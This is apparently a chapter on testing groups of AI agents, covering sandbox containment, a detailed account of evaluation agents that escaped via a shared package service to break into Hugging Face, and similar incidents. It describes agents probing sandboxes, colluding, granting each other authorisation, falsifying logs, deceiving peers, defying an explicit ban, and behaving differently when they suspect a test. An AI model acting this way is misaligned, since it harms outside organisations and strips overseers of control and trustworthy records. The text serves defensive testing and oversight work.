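A simulation misses whatever its builder left out. Agents with three tools can't show that they choose badly among thirty, and a run of one hour won't reveal a habit that takes a week to form, such as waiting for an informal reviewer. Adding detail only partly helps, because a detailed simulation has more settings that the tester must match to the real company. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for the gap with a safety factor $n$, as engineers do with bridges:

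$$p_{\text{real}} \approx n \times p_{\text{simulated}}$$

If 2% of simulated runs break the rule about unanswered bug reports, and the tester chooses $n = 5$, the company should plan for 10%. The choice of $n$ is a judgement about how far to trust the simulation. Multiplying by $n$ doesn't account for failures that never appeared in simulation, because five times zero is zero. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for those failures by deliberately attacking the group (red teaming) rather than endlessly repeating ordinary runs. They want the attackers to be independent of the developers, because the developers have a deadline to meet.

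Before moving on, the group should meet its requirements under attack as well as in normal conditions. It is also worth planting a known fault, such as two agents with conflicting orders, to check that the simulation can show a failure at all.

In the sandbox, the agents work with real tools on a copy of the real repository. Programs compile, tests run, and two agents can overwrite each other's work. The tester sees how the group handles slow servers, merge conflicts and error messages that nobody thought to simulate. There are still no customers or real deadlines, and agents may notice this. The sandbox is also the first stage at which the test can hurt someone, because an agent that can run code can try to escape. The group should move to the next stage only if it has run at full size and for as long as intended, the testers can explain every outside connection the agents attempted, and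 a rehearsed emergency stop has worked.

In a pilot, the group does real work within limits. The company would learn more by keeping all 30 agents and restricting what they can touch, perhaps to internal tools whose changes an engineer can reverse, than by using fewer agents, since five self-organising agents may never form the patterns that 30 do. A pilot provides the first evidence from real conditions, though only about the part of the company it covers. Two good weeks on internal tools show little about the payment system or about failures that happen once a year. The company should extend the agents' access only after somebody has reviewed the incidents and near misses and reversed a few changes to confirm that this works, and it should decide on full release separately.

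### Closing a route can give agents a reason to look for another

Realism and containment conflict most in the sandbox. The maintenance agents update libraries, so a realistic test has to give them a download service, which connects the sandbox to the outside world. Removing the service makes the test safer but makes many of the jobs impossible.

Impossible tasks are a hazard in themselves. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident traces the trouble back to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox blocked access to them. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to break through one of the few services it could reach. On 12 May, another agent couldn't get a protein database file it needed, so it left a note for any agents that might see it: "Agent seeks [filename];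 upload if found!" OpenAI later reviewed its training runs and found such probing particularly common where the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

So a tester who closes a route should also remove the jobs that need it. The maintenance company can partly solve this by filling a store with every library version the jobs require, disconnecting it from the internet, and giving each run its own copy. The test then can't show how the group reacts to a security hole announced that morning, unless the testers invent one. That seems acceptable at this stage, since the pilot can test it later.

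Isolation also means something different for a self-organising group. OpenAI wanted its agents kept apart, so any message between them was a breach. The maintenance agents are supposed to talk to each other, so their sandbox needs a boundary around the whole group and another between runs. The tester also has to know every communication channel inside the sandbox.

### How a test at OpenAI became an attack on Hugging Face

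OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and were not meant to have internet access or contact with one another. But they needed to install software packages, so the sandboxes could all reach a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and many used the same login.

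Agents could leave files on that service for other agents to find, and by late May they were using it as a message board. Some of their posts helped other agents reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to stop this before anyone outside the company was hurt.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both, but the board's significance did not reach the people who later led the July response |
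| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network, and a monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brought down the package service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
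| 19–20 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and an alert went off | Investigators found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |

Rebuilding the service wiped the first message board as a side effect. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, but OpenAI's own account is worse in one respect, because an internal team had seen agents posting in May and the responders of 27 June had linked the activity to an evaluation that was using the service as an improvised board. The leaders of the July response did not know of the board or understand what it meant. They treated the problem as a software security flaw, fixed it and restarted the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same criticism in its headline.

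The wipe removed the messages but did not change the model. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, partly while the first board was in use. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help in another part of the package service, which became the main board.

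The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests advanced AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Within three hours of the first message, 53 had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get credit for tasks they couldn't solve.

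Some agents thought that datasets on Hugging Face might hold answers or clues about how they would be scored. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems using login details they found exposed online, as well as previously unknown software flaws. About 700 took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The attacking agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

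Many of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, ending the attack six days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

### Which parts of the design failed?

The choice of tasks was a large part of the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board. The figures therefore don't show how much of the effect came from tasks being impossible and how much from agents having more time. The distinction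 may matter little to a tester, since both conditions apply to an agent that has days of computing time and no prospect of success.

Agents that had been stuck on their own began working together through the shared package service. One agent found the exposed login details and posted them, and others used them in separate runs. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

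Agents also accepted each other's permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents refused to take part. If the maintenance agents could record an engineer's approval on their own message board, one of them could approve a change to the payment system in the same way.

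Nobody was systematically reading the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, although many of the agents openly discussed the attack there. Accounts differ on why. Anderson states that OpenAI intentionally disabled the monitoring. OpenAI writes that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations" because it had not extended them to all internal tests. OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring was running, and it raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July. A halt on 27 June would have come two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Better monitoring would have produced earlier and clearer warnings, but OpenAI also failed to act fully on the ones it got.

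The damage to Hugging Face may have been a rare outcome, but OpenAI's own timeline shows that the conditions behind it were common. OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Yet unintentionally impossible tasks had led agents to probe the same service in at least two separate training runs in May, and after the ExploitGym runs restarted, agents set up two new boards within little more than a day.

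The independent evidence for this has limits, which METR describes in detail. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them in advance. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that the report notes any removal important to the conclusions. The investigators could not query the main model or retrieve data themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

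To check its coverage, METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. It estimates that its transcripts include the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the main board, so the number of agents and the course of the attack are fairly well established. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the warnings or its remedies, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

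### Tests that started with the internet open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month, but it involved no escape. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had disabled some safety filters. Like OpenAI, AISI wanted to find the limits of what the models could do.

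Between 25 and 28 July, agents made 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of these runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In one case, Anderson writes, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

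AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and ended the tests. It reacted much faster than OpenAI did, but only on the last of four days of unsanctioned activity. The behaviour was also more severe than AISI had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes another factor in AISI's report, that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Telling them is easy and worth doing, but the OpenAI case suggests that it isn't enough. ExploitGym's instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope but then joined in anyway.

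Anderson reports that AISI's Mythos 5 agents also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that others had created. This undermines the measurement as well as the containment. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but if one run influenced another, the runs aren't 122 separate trials and the tester can't treat that 8% as an ordinary failure rate.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. This differed from the other two cases, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and OpenAI's agents had forced their way out. A misconfigured test is a more mundane danger, and probably the most likely one for a software company with no AI security specialists.

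### A containment checklist

The table turns these failures into things the maintenance company can do before and during a sandbox test.

| Precaution | What it means for the 30 agents | Failure behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of shared resources | List everything that two agents, or two runs, can both read or change | A package service became a message board |
| Proof that the tasks can be solved | Complete each job once inside the sandbox, using only the agents' tools and permissions | Unsolved tasks dominated the discussion on OpenAI's board |
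| Limits on credentials and network | Give each run its own short-lived logins and no route to the internet | OpenAI's sandboxes shared a login, and AISI's had the open internet |
| Logs that the agents can't alter | Record every action from outside the machines they control | Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts |
| Live monitoring | Check actions, messages and reasoning during the run | OpenAI did not identify the attack until a week after it was over |
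| Rehearsed stop conditions | Decide which events end a run, then stage one without warning | On-call staff let the run of 27 June continue |
| Named people who can halt the test | Put one person on every shift who can stop it without asking anyone | What one team saw in May did not reach the leaders of the July response |

An inventory made from a system diagram would probably have missed OpenAI's message board, because the diagram would have shown a service for downloading packages. A practical check is to start two runs that should be separate and have a security engineer, or a closely supervised AI agent, try to pass a note between them and to reach an outside address. This takes perhaps a day and should catch the simpler misconfigurations.

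The tester can easily prove that a planted bug can be fixed, because they know the repair. For open-ended jobs, the tester may have no proof that a solution exists. They can then accept "I can't do this, and here is why" as a valid result and limit how long agents may try. Otherwise, agents are under pressure to find some other way to finish.

METR's transcripts are the clearest evidence that independent logs are needed. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, though METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs. Either way, the company should keep a second record that the agents cannot reach, such as network traffic captured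 outside the sandbox, and compare the two.

Stop conditions should be simple enough that nobody needs to debate whether one has been met. For example, the run could end if an agent contacts an outside address, obtains a permission that nobody gave it, or leaves a message outside the official board. At 100 jobs an hour, a half-hour discussion lets another 50 jobs through, so a program should enforce the most important conditions, and people should decide whether to restart. The person who approves a restart should have to explain in writing both why and how the agents did what they did. OpenAI's evaluations resumed two days after the security alert of 5 July, before anyone responsible had understood what the agents had been doing.

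### Have the remedies worked?

OpenAI has adopted several of these precautions. It removed the package service from the sandboxes concerned, moved risky code into more strongly isolated virtual machines and added a second, independent layer of network controls. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses a weakness seen on 27 June, when staff let the run continue despite a genuine alarm. It helps only if OpenAI classes such an alert as most severe, and in August the company was still developing the severity scale.

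Other measures were unfinished in August, including a tool to halt evaluations across the company and automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert. OpenAI was also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, but it published no results from this training with its two reports.

The evidence OpenAI published in August comes from tests it ran itself after the event. It ran its current monitor on records of the incident and concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour knowing what had happened, so the monitor may do less well on the next incident.

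OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. That might still not be enough for a large group. If, for illustration, 2% of agents would otherwise try to break out and the safeguards cut this to 0.02%, a test with 20,000 agents would still include an average of four that try. Even that few could matter, since a single agent started the main message board.

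Some of the public safeguards can't protect this kind of test. ExploitGym consists of attacking software, and OpenAI notes that its cybersecurity filters would have flagged the agents' work on it as unsafe. A company that wants to measure dangerous abilities has to leave such filters off and rely on the sandbox, the monitors and the people watching. The maintenance company can leave every safeguard on, because its agents have no need to attack anything.

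More convincing evidence would come from outsiders who had no part in designing the remedies. They could give a large group a few impossible tasks, leave a hidden channel open inside an otherwise sealed environment, and time how long the staff on duty take to notice and stop the run.

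## Choosing scenarios and the number of runs

Once the sandbox is sealed, the tester decides which scenarios to put the 30 maintenance agents in and how often to repeat each one. A scenario is the full set of conditions for a run: which agents take part, what they can read and use, and what happens around them while they work. Repeating one quiet week 100 times shows only how the group handles quiet weeks. Running 100 different scenarios once each tests more conditions, but when a run fails, the tester can't tell whether the failure was a fluke or would happen every time.

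### Seven things to vary

The settings in this table are examples for the maintenance group.

| What varies | Three possible settings | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 10, 30 or 60 agents | A message board that works for 10 agents may overwhelm 60 |
| Mix of models | One model, two in equal parts, or one newcomer among 29 | Agents may copy or misread peers that behave differently |
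| Order of arrival | All at once, one every ten minutes, or half replaced midway | Early agents may claim the best jobs or set habits for the rest |
| Length of run | A day, a week or a month | Some roles and habits take days to form |
| Memory | Empty, a week old or partly out of date | Agents may act on facts that are no longer true |
| Channels | Repository only, with a message board, or with private messages | Private messages let two agents agree on something unseen |
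| Outside events | A quiet week, a new security hole, or a hole just before a release | Deadlines make agents compete for the same files |

The mix of models can change without anyone planning it, for instance when the company upgrades ten agents a week before the others. The order in which agents start is also easy to overlook. Staggered starts might have prevented the clash of branch names in Anthropic's game-building trial.

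Seven factors with three settings each make $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations, far too many to test if each run takes a week. Software testers often use a smaller set in which every pair of settings from different factors occurs together at least once, which here takes only 18 well-chosen combinations. These would expose a failure that happens whenever 60 agents have private messages, but they could miss one that happens only when a release is also approaching.

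### Why a small test group can mislead

Testing five agents costs much less than testing 30, but some group behaviour appears only above a certain size. Buhl and colleagues (2006), in *From Disorder to Order in Marching Locusts*, watched young desert locusts in a ring-shaped arena. When only a few insects were moving, each mostly moved independently. With 10 to 25, they marched together for long periods but sometimes all reversed direction. With 30 or more, they soon settled on one direction and kept to it. The individual insects were no different in the larger groups, and watching only five would have given little reason to expect them to march together.

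A simple calculation shows how a group of AI agents could have a threshold too. Suppose one agent's mistake has a 5% chance of misleading each of the other agents, and each agent it misleads can mislead others in the same way. In a group of $n$ agents, the first mistake directly misleads an average of

$$R = 0.05\,(n-1)$$

others. That is 0.2 agents in a group of 5, 0.7 in a group of 15 and 1.45 in a group of 30. When $R$ is below 1, chains of mistakes tend to die out. Above 1, they can run through much of the group, just as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. A tester who saw mistakes fizzle out among 5 agents and again among 15 could easily, and wrongly, expect the same of 30.

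The 5% is an invented figure, and the real one may change with the number of agents, because agents may read less of a crowded message board. So the tester needs runs at the full size. A few runs with 60 agents are also worthwhile, because they show whether the company is close to a change it would otherwise discover only after adding more agents.

### Searching for failures

Some failures occur only under a combination of conditions that random scenarios would almost never produce. Search-based testing looks for these failures by altering scenarios that nearly went wrong.

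The tester first needs a score for how near a run came to failure. Requirement 4 allows the agents to break at most three services in the same hour, so a suitable score is

$$s = \max_t \frac{B(t)}{4}$$

where $B(t)$ is the number of services broken in the hour up to time $t$. A run that breaks two services at worst scores 0.5, and a run fails when its score reaches 1. The search then goes as follows:

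1. Generate 40 random scenarios, run each three times and average its scores.
2. Keep the ten scenarios with the highest averages.
3. Make altered copies of them (mutation). The tester's program might move a security hole closer to a release, change one agent's model, or join the first half of one scenario to the second half of another.
4. Run the copies, score them and select again.
5. Repeat until the group fails or the budget runs out.

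A search works poorly when the score guiding it is uninformative. Requirement 1 is hard to score usefully because an agent either changes the payment system without approval or doesn't, so most runs would score zero. The tester could instead count the steps an agent took towards an unapproved change before stopping. Testers also need fresh runs to confirm any failure the search finds, because the highest of several hundred noisy scores is partly due to luck.

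Jordan Kidney and Jörg Denzinger applied this approach to groups of agents in *Testing the Limits of Emergent Behavior in MAS Using Learning of Cooperative Behavior* (2006). They added "tester agents", which stood in for users or other systems, and evolved these agents' actions to make the group show unwanted emergent behaviour. They tried it on a team of agents in a rescue simulator. Whoever uses the method must be able to recognise the unwanted pattern but doesn't need to know its cause, which is useful for emergent behaviour. In the maintenance company, the tester agents could play engineers who file bug reports and announce releases at awkward moments.

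In *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) extended the search to systems with a component that learned its behaviour from data. Whether such a component's error is dangerous depends on the situation. A car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian still stops, so that error may do no harm. Sharifi's method therefore searches for dangerous combinations of situation and component behaviour. It splits this large problem into smaller ones and evolves their solutions together. Because the same conditions don't always produce the same result, it treats the boundary between safe and unsafe as probabilistic.

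In a case study of an autonomous vehicle, the method was more effective and efficient than a standard genetic algorithm (a search by mutation and selection like the one above). This is encouraging, but testing a learned component in a simulated vehicle is a much smaller problem than testing 30 language-model agents, whose runs can take days. A search over week-long runs might complete only a few generations, so it would make sense to search in short simulations first and repeat the worst scenarios at full length.

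The company can't learn from search how often failures will happen in use. If 12 of 300 search runs fail, 4% is not an estimate of the failure rate in use, because the search was designed to find failures. To estimate that rate, the tester has to draw scenarios at random in the proportions the company expects to meet, perhaps from its own records of releases and security holes. Random sampling is less efficient at finding failures, because most of the runs cover ordinary weeks.

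Search and random sampling can work together. Suppose a search finds that the group breaks four services when two security holes appear on the day of a release, and the failure recurs in 10 of 30 fresh runs. If the company's records show two such days a year, the company can expect a failure from this cause about every 18 months. After repairing the fault, the tester should draw a new random sample, because the old runs tested the group as it was before the repair.

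### How many clean runs are enough?

A group that passes every run has not shown that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 clean runs, the bound is about 3%. To lower it to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean runs. If each run lasts a week, that takes 58 years in a single sandbox, or 30 weeks with 100 sandboxes running at once.

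A bound of 3% may sound reassuring until somebody works out what it means over a year. If a run stands for one week of work and the weeks are independent, a 3% weekly risk gives

$$1 - 0.97^{52} \approx 79\%$$

as the chance of at least one failure in a year. So 100 clean weeks in the sandbox can't rule out that the group will probably fail within its first year. With the 0.1% bound, the yearly figure is 5%.

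When some runs fail, a small sample leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. If 2 of 20 runs fail, the observed rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. Comparing two versions of a group takes even more runs. If a change of instructions raised the failure rate from 2% to 5%, the company would need nearly 600 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With a few dozen runs, it can detect only very large differences.

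### Why 600 agents may count as 39

Twenty runs with 30 agents each produce 600 records of individual behaviour, and it is tempting to treat them as 600 trials. But agents in the same run read the same board and respond to each other, so their results tend to agree. The independent unit is the run. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of agents per run and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two agents in the same run. Dividing the number of records by $D$ gives the number of independent observations they are worth. With $m=30$ and $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 29 \times 0.5 = 15.5$, and 600 records count as about 39.

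| Correlation within a run | Design effect | What 600 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 39 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between agents in the same run removes about three-quarters of the apparent evidence, and adding agents does little to recover it. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 runs provide no more information than 40 independent observations, however many agents each run contains.

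The tester also has to estimate the correlation from the same 20 runs, which give only a rough value. It is safer to record one pass or failure per run for each requirement. Group requirements have to be recorded this way, since a run has only one worst hour for broken services.

Separate runs may depend on one another, as in AISI's tests. If runs share a message board or a cache of old results, each extra run adds less evidence than an independent run would.

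### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A company that can't afford 3,000 runs may try to estimate the rate of a rare failure from milder events. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the agents broke at least one service in 200 runs, at least two in the same hour in 40, and at least three in the same hour in 8. Each count is a fifth of the one before. If the pattern continues, the agents would break at least four services in the same hour in 1.6 runs per 1,000, or 0.16%.

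Extending the pattern seen in ordinary runs to estimate the chance of a serious failure assumes that serious failures are bigger versions of mild ones. But in a group of similar agents, a shared blind spot can break ten services at once without first breaking one or two. As in the earlier example of shared errors, ordinary runs may barely show such a cause, so the estimate could be millions of times too low.

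A method called multilevel splitting observes each step towards failure instead of guessing the last one. The tester saves the complete state of runs that have broken one service, restarts copies from there, saves those that go on to break two, and continues. Multiplying the proportions gives the failure rate:

$$P(4) = P(1)\times P(2 \mid 1)\times P(3 \mid 2)\times P(4 \mid 3)$$

Here $P(3 \mid 2)$ is the chance of reaching three broken services after reaching two. If each proportion is one-fifth, the result is again 0.16%, but the tester needs only a few hundred partial runs because no step is rare. With full runs alone, the tester would need about 6,250 to see ten such failures.

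Splitting is hard because the tester must be able to restore the whole group, including every agent's memory, the message board and the repository. Copies from one saved moment share a history, so the tester also needs many different starting points. Splitting can still miss a failure that skips the intermediate levels. These methods are more believable for failures that build up gradually, such as a growing queue of conflicting changes, than for sudden ones.

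### Five towns with ten agents each

The best-known long experiments on groups of agents come from the American company Emergence AI. For *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had memories, jobs such as engineer or mediator, and more than 120 tools. They could vote on laws, and they lost energy if they didn't maintain their resources. They were told that the rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but they had tools to commit them. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mix of those four models. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town.

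The table combines figures from the company's paper with crime counts that Verdict reported for Grok and Fortune (2026) for Gemini and GPT-5-mini.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | How it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Laws and voting alongside constant crime |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All dead within four days |
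| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes, and all activity over in seven days |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | The most votes and the most disagreement |

An important strength of the design is that it changes the model and tries to hold everything else constant, but the number of runs is a weak point. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times" and saw the same broad pattern, but they don't give the number. All their figures come from one run per town, which they selected as representative. heise online's *Research simulation* reports over 350 crimes for the mixed town, compared with 237 in the paper. The difference could come from another run or another way of counting.

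If the ten agents in a town were independent, survival of 10 out of 10 with Claude and 0 out of 10 with Grok would be overwhelming evidence of a difference, since chance would produce a split that clean about once in 92,000 trials. But the agents depended on each other for resources and could vote to remove one another, so each run gives only one result per model, the fate of the whole town. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the number of runs, which is given only as "several". If there were three runs per model, and all the Claude towns survived while all the Grok towns collapsed, chance would divide the three collapses among the six towns that cleanly one time in ten. With five runs per model, the same pattern would occur by chance once in 126.

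The choice of model still probably made a large difference, since the gaps are huge and the company reports seeing the pattern repeatedly. The exact counts are much less reliable. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claim about which model is better, and they used cheap models instead of each developer's strongest.

The paper's boldest conclusion is that agents adopt the habits of those around them. This may well be true, but comparing agents in their own towns with agents in one mixed town can't establish it. Verdict reported that Claude agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town after behaving well among themselves, but the paper records three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. The Grok agents changed more, from a violation rate of 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, but there were only three of them in the mixed town, in one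 published run. The three Gemini agents in that town had rates of 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%, so agents with the same model in the same run differed by a larger factor than the change in the Grok agents' rate.

The company also attributes the crimes to the length of the runs. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers say that the models had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The May results fit this poorly. Grok's 183 crimes happened within four days, and crime in the Gemini town rose at a nearly constant rate from beginning to end. The long runs showed how the towns ended up, but the bad behaviour mostly started early.

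The results also depend on what is counted. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, 18, nearly all by agents that begged for credits while hiding the ones they had. Akkil and colleagues checked these cases against the town's accounts. In the mixed town, they confirmed only 12 of the 28 possible deceptions that a language model had flagged.

### The September experiment

In September, Emergence AI released a second experiment with newer models and staged attacks. Inc. Russia describes eight towns of ten agents each. Seven towns used a single model each, and the eighth used a mix. Most ran for 16 days, and the mixed town ran for 21. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) counts seven towns, apparently leaving out the mixed one.

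Between days 4 and 7, the researchers sent the agents malicious links and instructions. In all seven towns that lasted long enough, agents recognised the threat and warned others, but some still engaged with the material or saved it to memory as useful information. On day 10, every agent saw a forged memo about a law that would shut their world down. Agents in every town began acting on the memo without checking it first. Within 78 minutes, agents in the Gemini town had passed an act to preserve the town's legacy. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, and those in the Claude town took two days to publish one.

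The Claude agents also decided that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, and four people replied. The agents kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. After the researchers closed the route, the agents took a collective "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81% fewer messages.

According to Inc. Russia, each condition had one town. A single run can prove that something is possible, so the attempts to reach outsiders despite an explicit ban are a serious finding, but it can't show how often such attempts happen. Angelo (2026) writes in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that agents can "easily" team up to get around restrictions, but eight towns with different models are little evidence of how easily. Every surviving town also went through the attacks before it saw the memo.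 Without similar towns that faced only one of these events, or neither, nobody can separate their effects from each other or from the passage of time.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the results. It builds agent systems for businesses, and Satya Nitta, its chief executive in May, used the first study to argue that safeguards inside models can't be enough and that agents need a separate layer of mathematically verified controls. This is a reason to want independent repetition, but not to dismiss the findings. The company released prompts, configurations and logs from the representative May runs, which makes repetition easier, but outsiders would also need the logs of the other runs to judge how representative the released ones were.

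The experiments are most useful to the maintenance company as a source of scenarios. The company could plant a forged memo announcing that the repository will close on Friday, run its own 30 agents through that week 100 times, and count the runs in which any agent checks the memo before the group acts on it.

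## Testing systems that respond to their context, including the test itself

Suppose the company plants its forged memo, and in 90 of 100 runs an agent checks it before the group acts. The agents may be careful, or they may have noticed that the memo came from a brand-new account in a repository without customers and concluded that somebody was testing them. Agents that check only when they suspect a test wouldn't protect the company from a real forgery, and the 90% figure doesn't show how many of the checks happened for that reason.

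Three kinds of context can change what the maintenance agents do:

- The task setting is the job and its circumstances, such as which systems it touches, how close a release is and what the instructions allow.
- Peers matter both by being there and by what the agent can see them doing.
- Signs of a test are anything that makes the work look unreal, such as invented customer names or a problem that seems designed to tempt.

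### Which changes does the company want?

Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley (2018) point out in *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* that the right behaviour may differ between settings. Inconsistency is therefore not necessarily a fault, and the tester has to write down in advance which changes in behaviour are desirable.

| Change in context | Change the company wants | Change it doesn't want |
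|---|---|---|
| A release is a day away | The agents postpone risky updates | They skip an engineer's approval to save time |
| Other agents are merging changes quickly | They check for conflicts more often | They stop asking for approval |
| Something suggests a test | None that affects a requirement | They follow the requirements more closely, or less |

The last row is strict because agents can be wrong about where they are. In a sandbox, an agent could reasonably delete a database that it would leave alone elsewhere, but it may mistake a real system for a sandbox. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports that some agents in AISI's July incident repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation, and explained away evidence that they were dealing with the real internet and real people. An agent that is less careful whenever it suspects a test will therefore sometimes be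 less careful with real customers.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, the tester holds the task fixed, changes one feature of the context and compares how often the group breaks a requirement. Abbass and colleagues observe that a system with hidden internal states can respond differently to the same input. Each run should therefore start from the same saved memories, message board and repository, as well as the same instructions.

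Say the tester gives the agents a week with an urgent fix to the payment system. In one version, the repository has "eval" in its name and the customers are numbered. The other version has realistic names and the usual chatter on the board. The group changes the payment system without approval in 4 of 200 runs of the version that looks like a test (2%), and in 18 of 200 runs of the one that looks like real use (9%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

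$$0.07 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times 0.98}{200}+\frac{0.09\times 0.91}{200}} \approx 0.07 \pm 0.044$$

or roughly 3 to 11 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A company that had run only the obvious test would have expected less than a quarter of the violations. It should plan around the 9%, not the average of the two rates, because its agents will work in conditions that look real. The ratio of 4.5 also gives the safety factor for simulations some basis in measurement, though it covers only this one difference between the test and real use.

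Even 9% may be too low, because the realistic version is still a test and the agents may sometimes see through it. Suppose they recognise the obvious test every time and the realistic one in 30% of runs, and that they break the rule in 2% of the runs in which they recognise a test. If $x$ is the rate when they suspect nothing, then

$$0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.7x = 0.09 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.12$$

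This assumes that the runs in which agents catch on are otherwise like the rest, so 12% is a rough correction.

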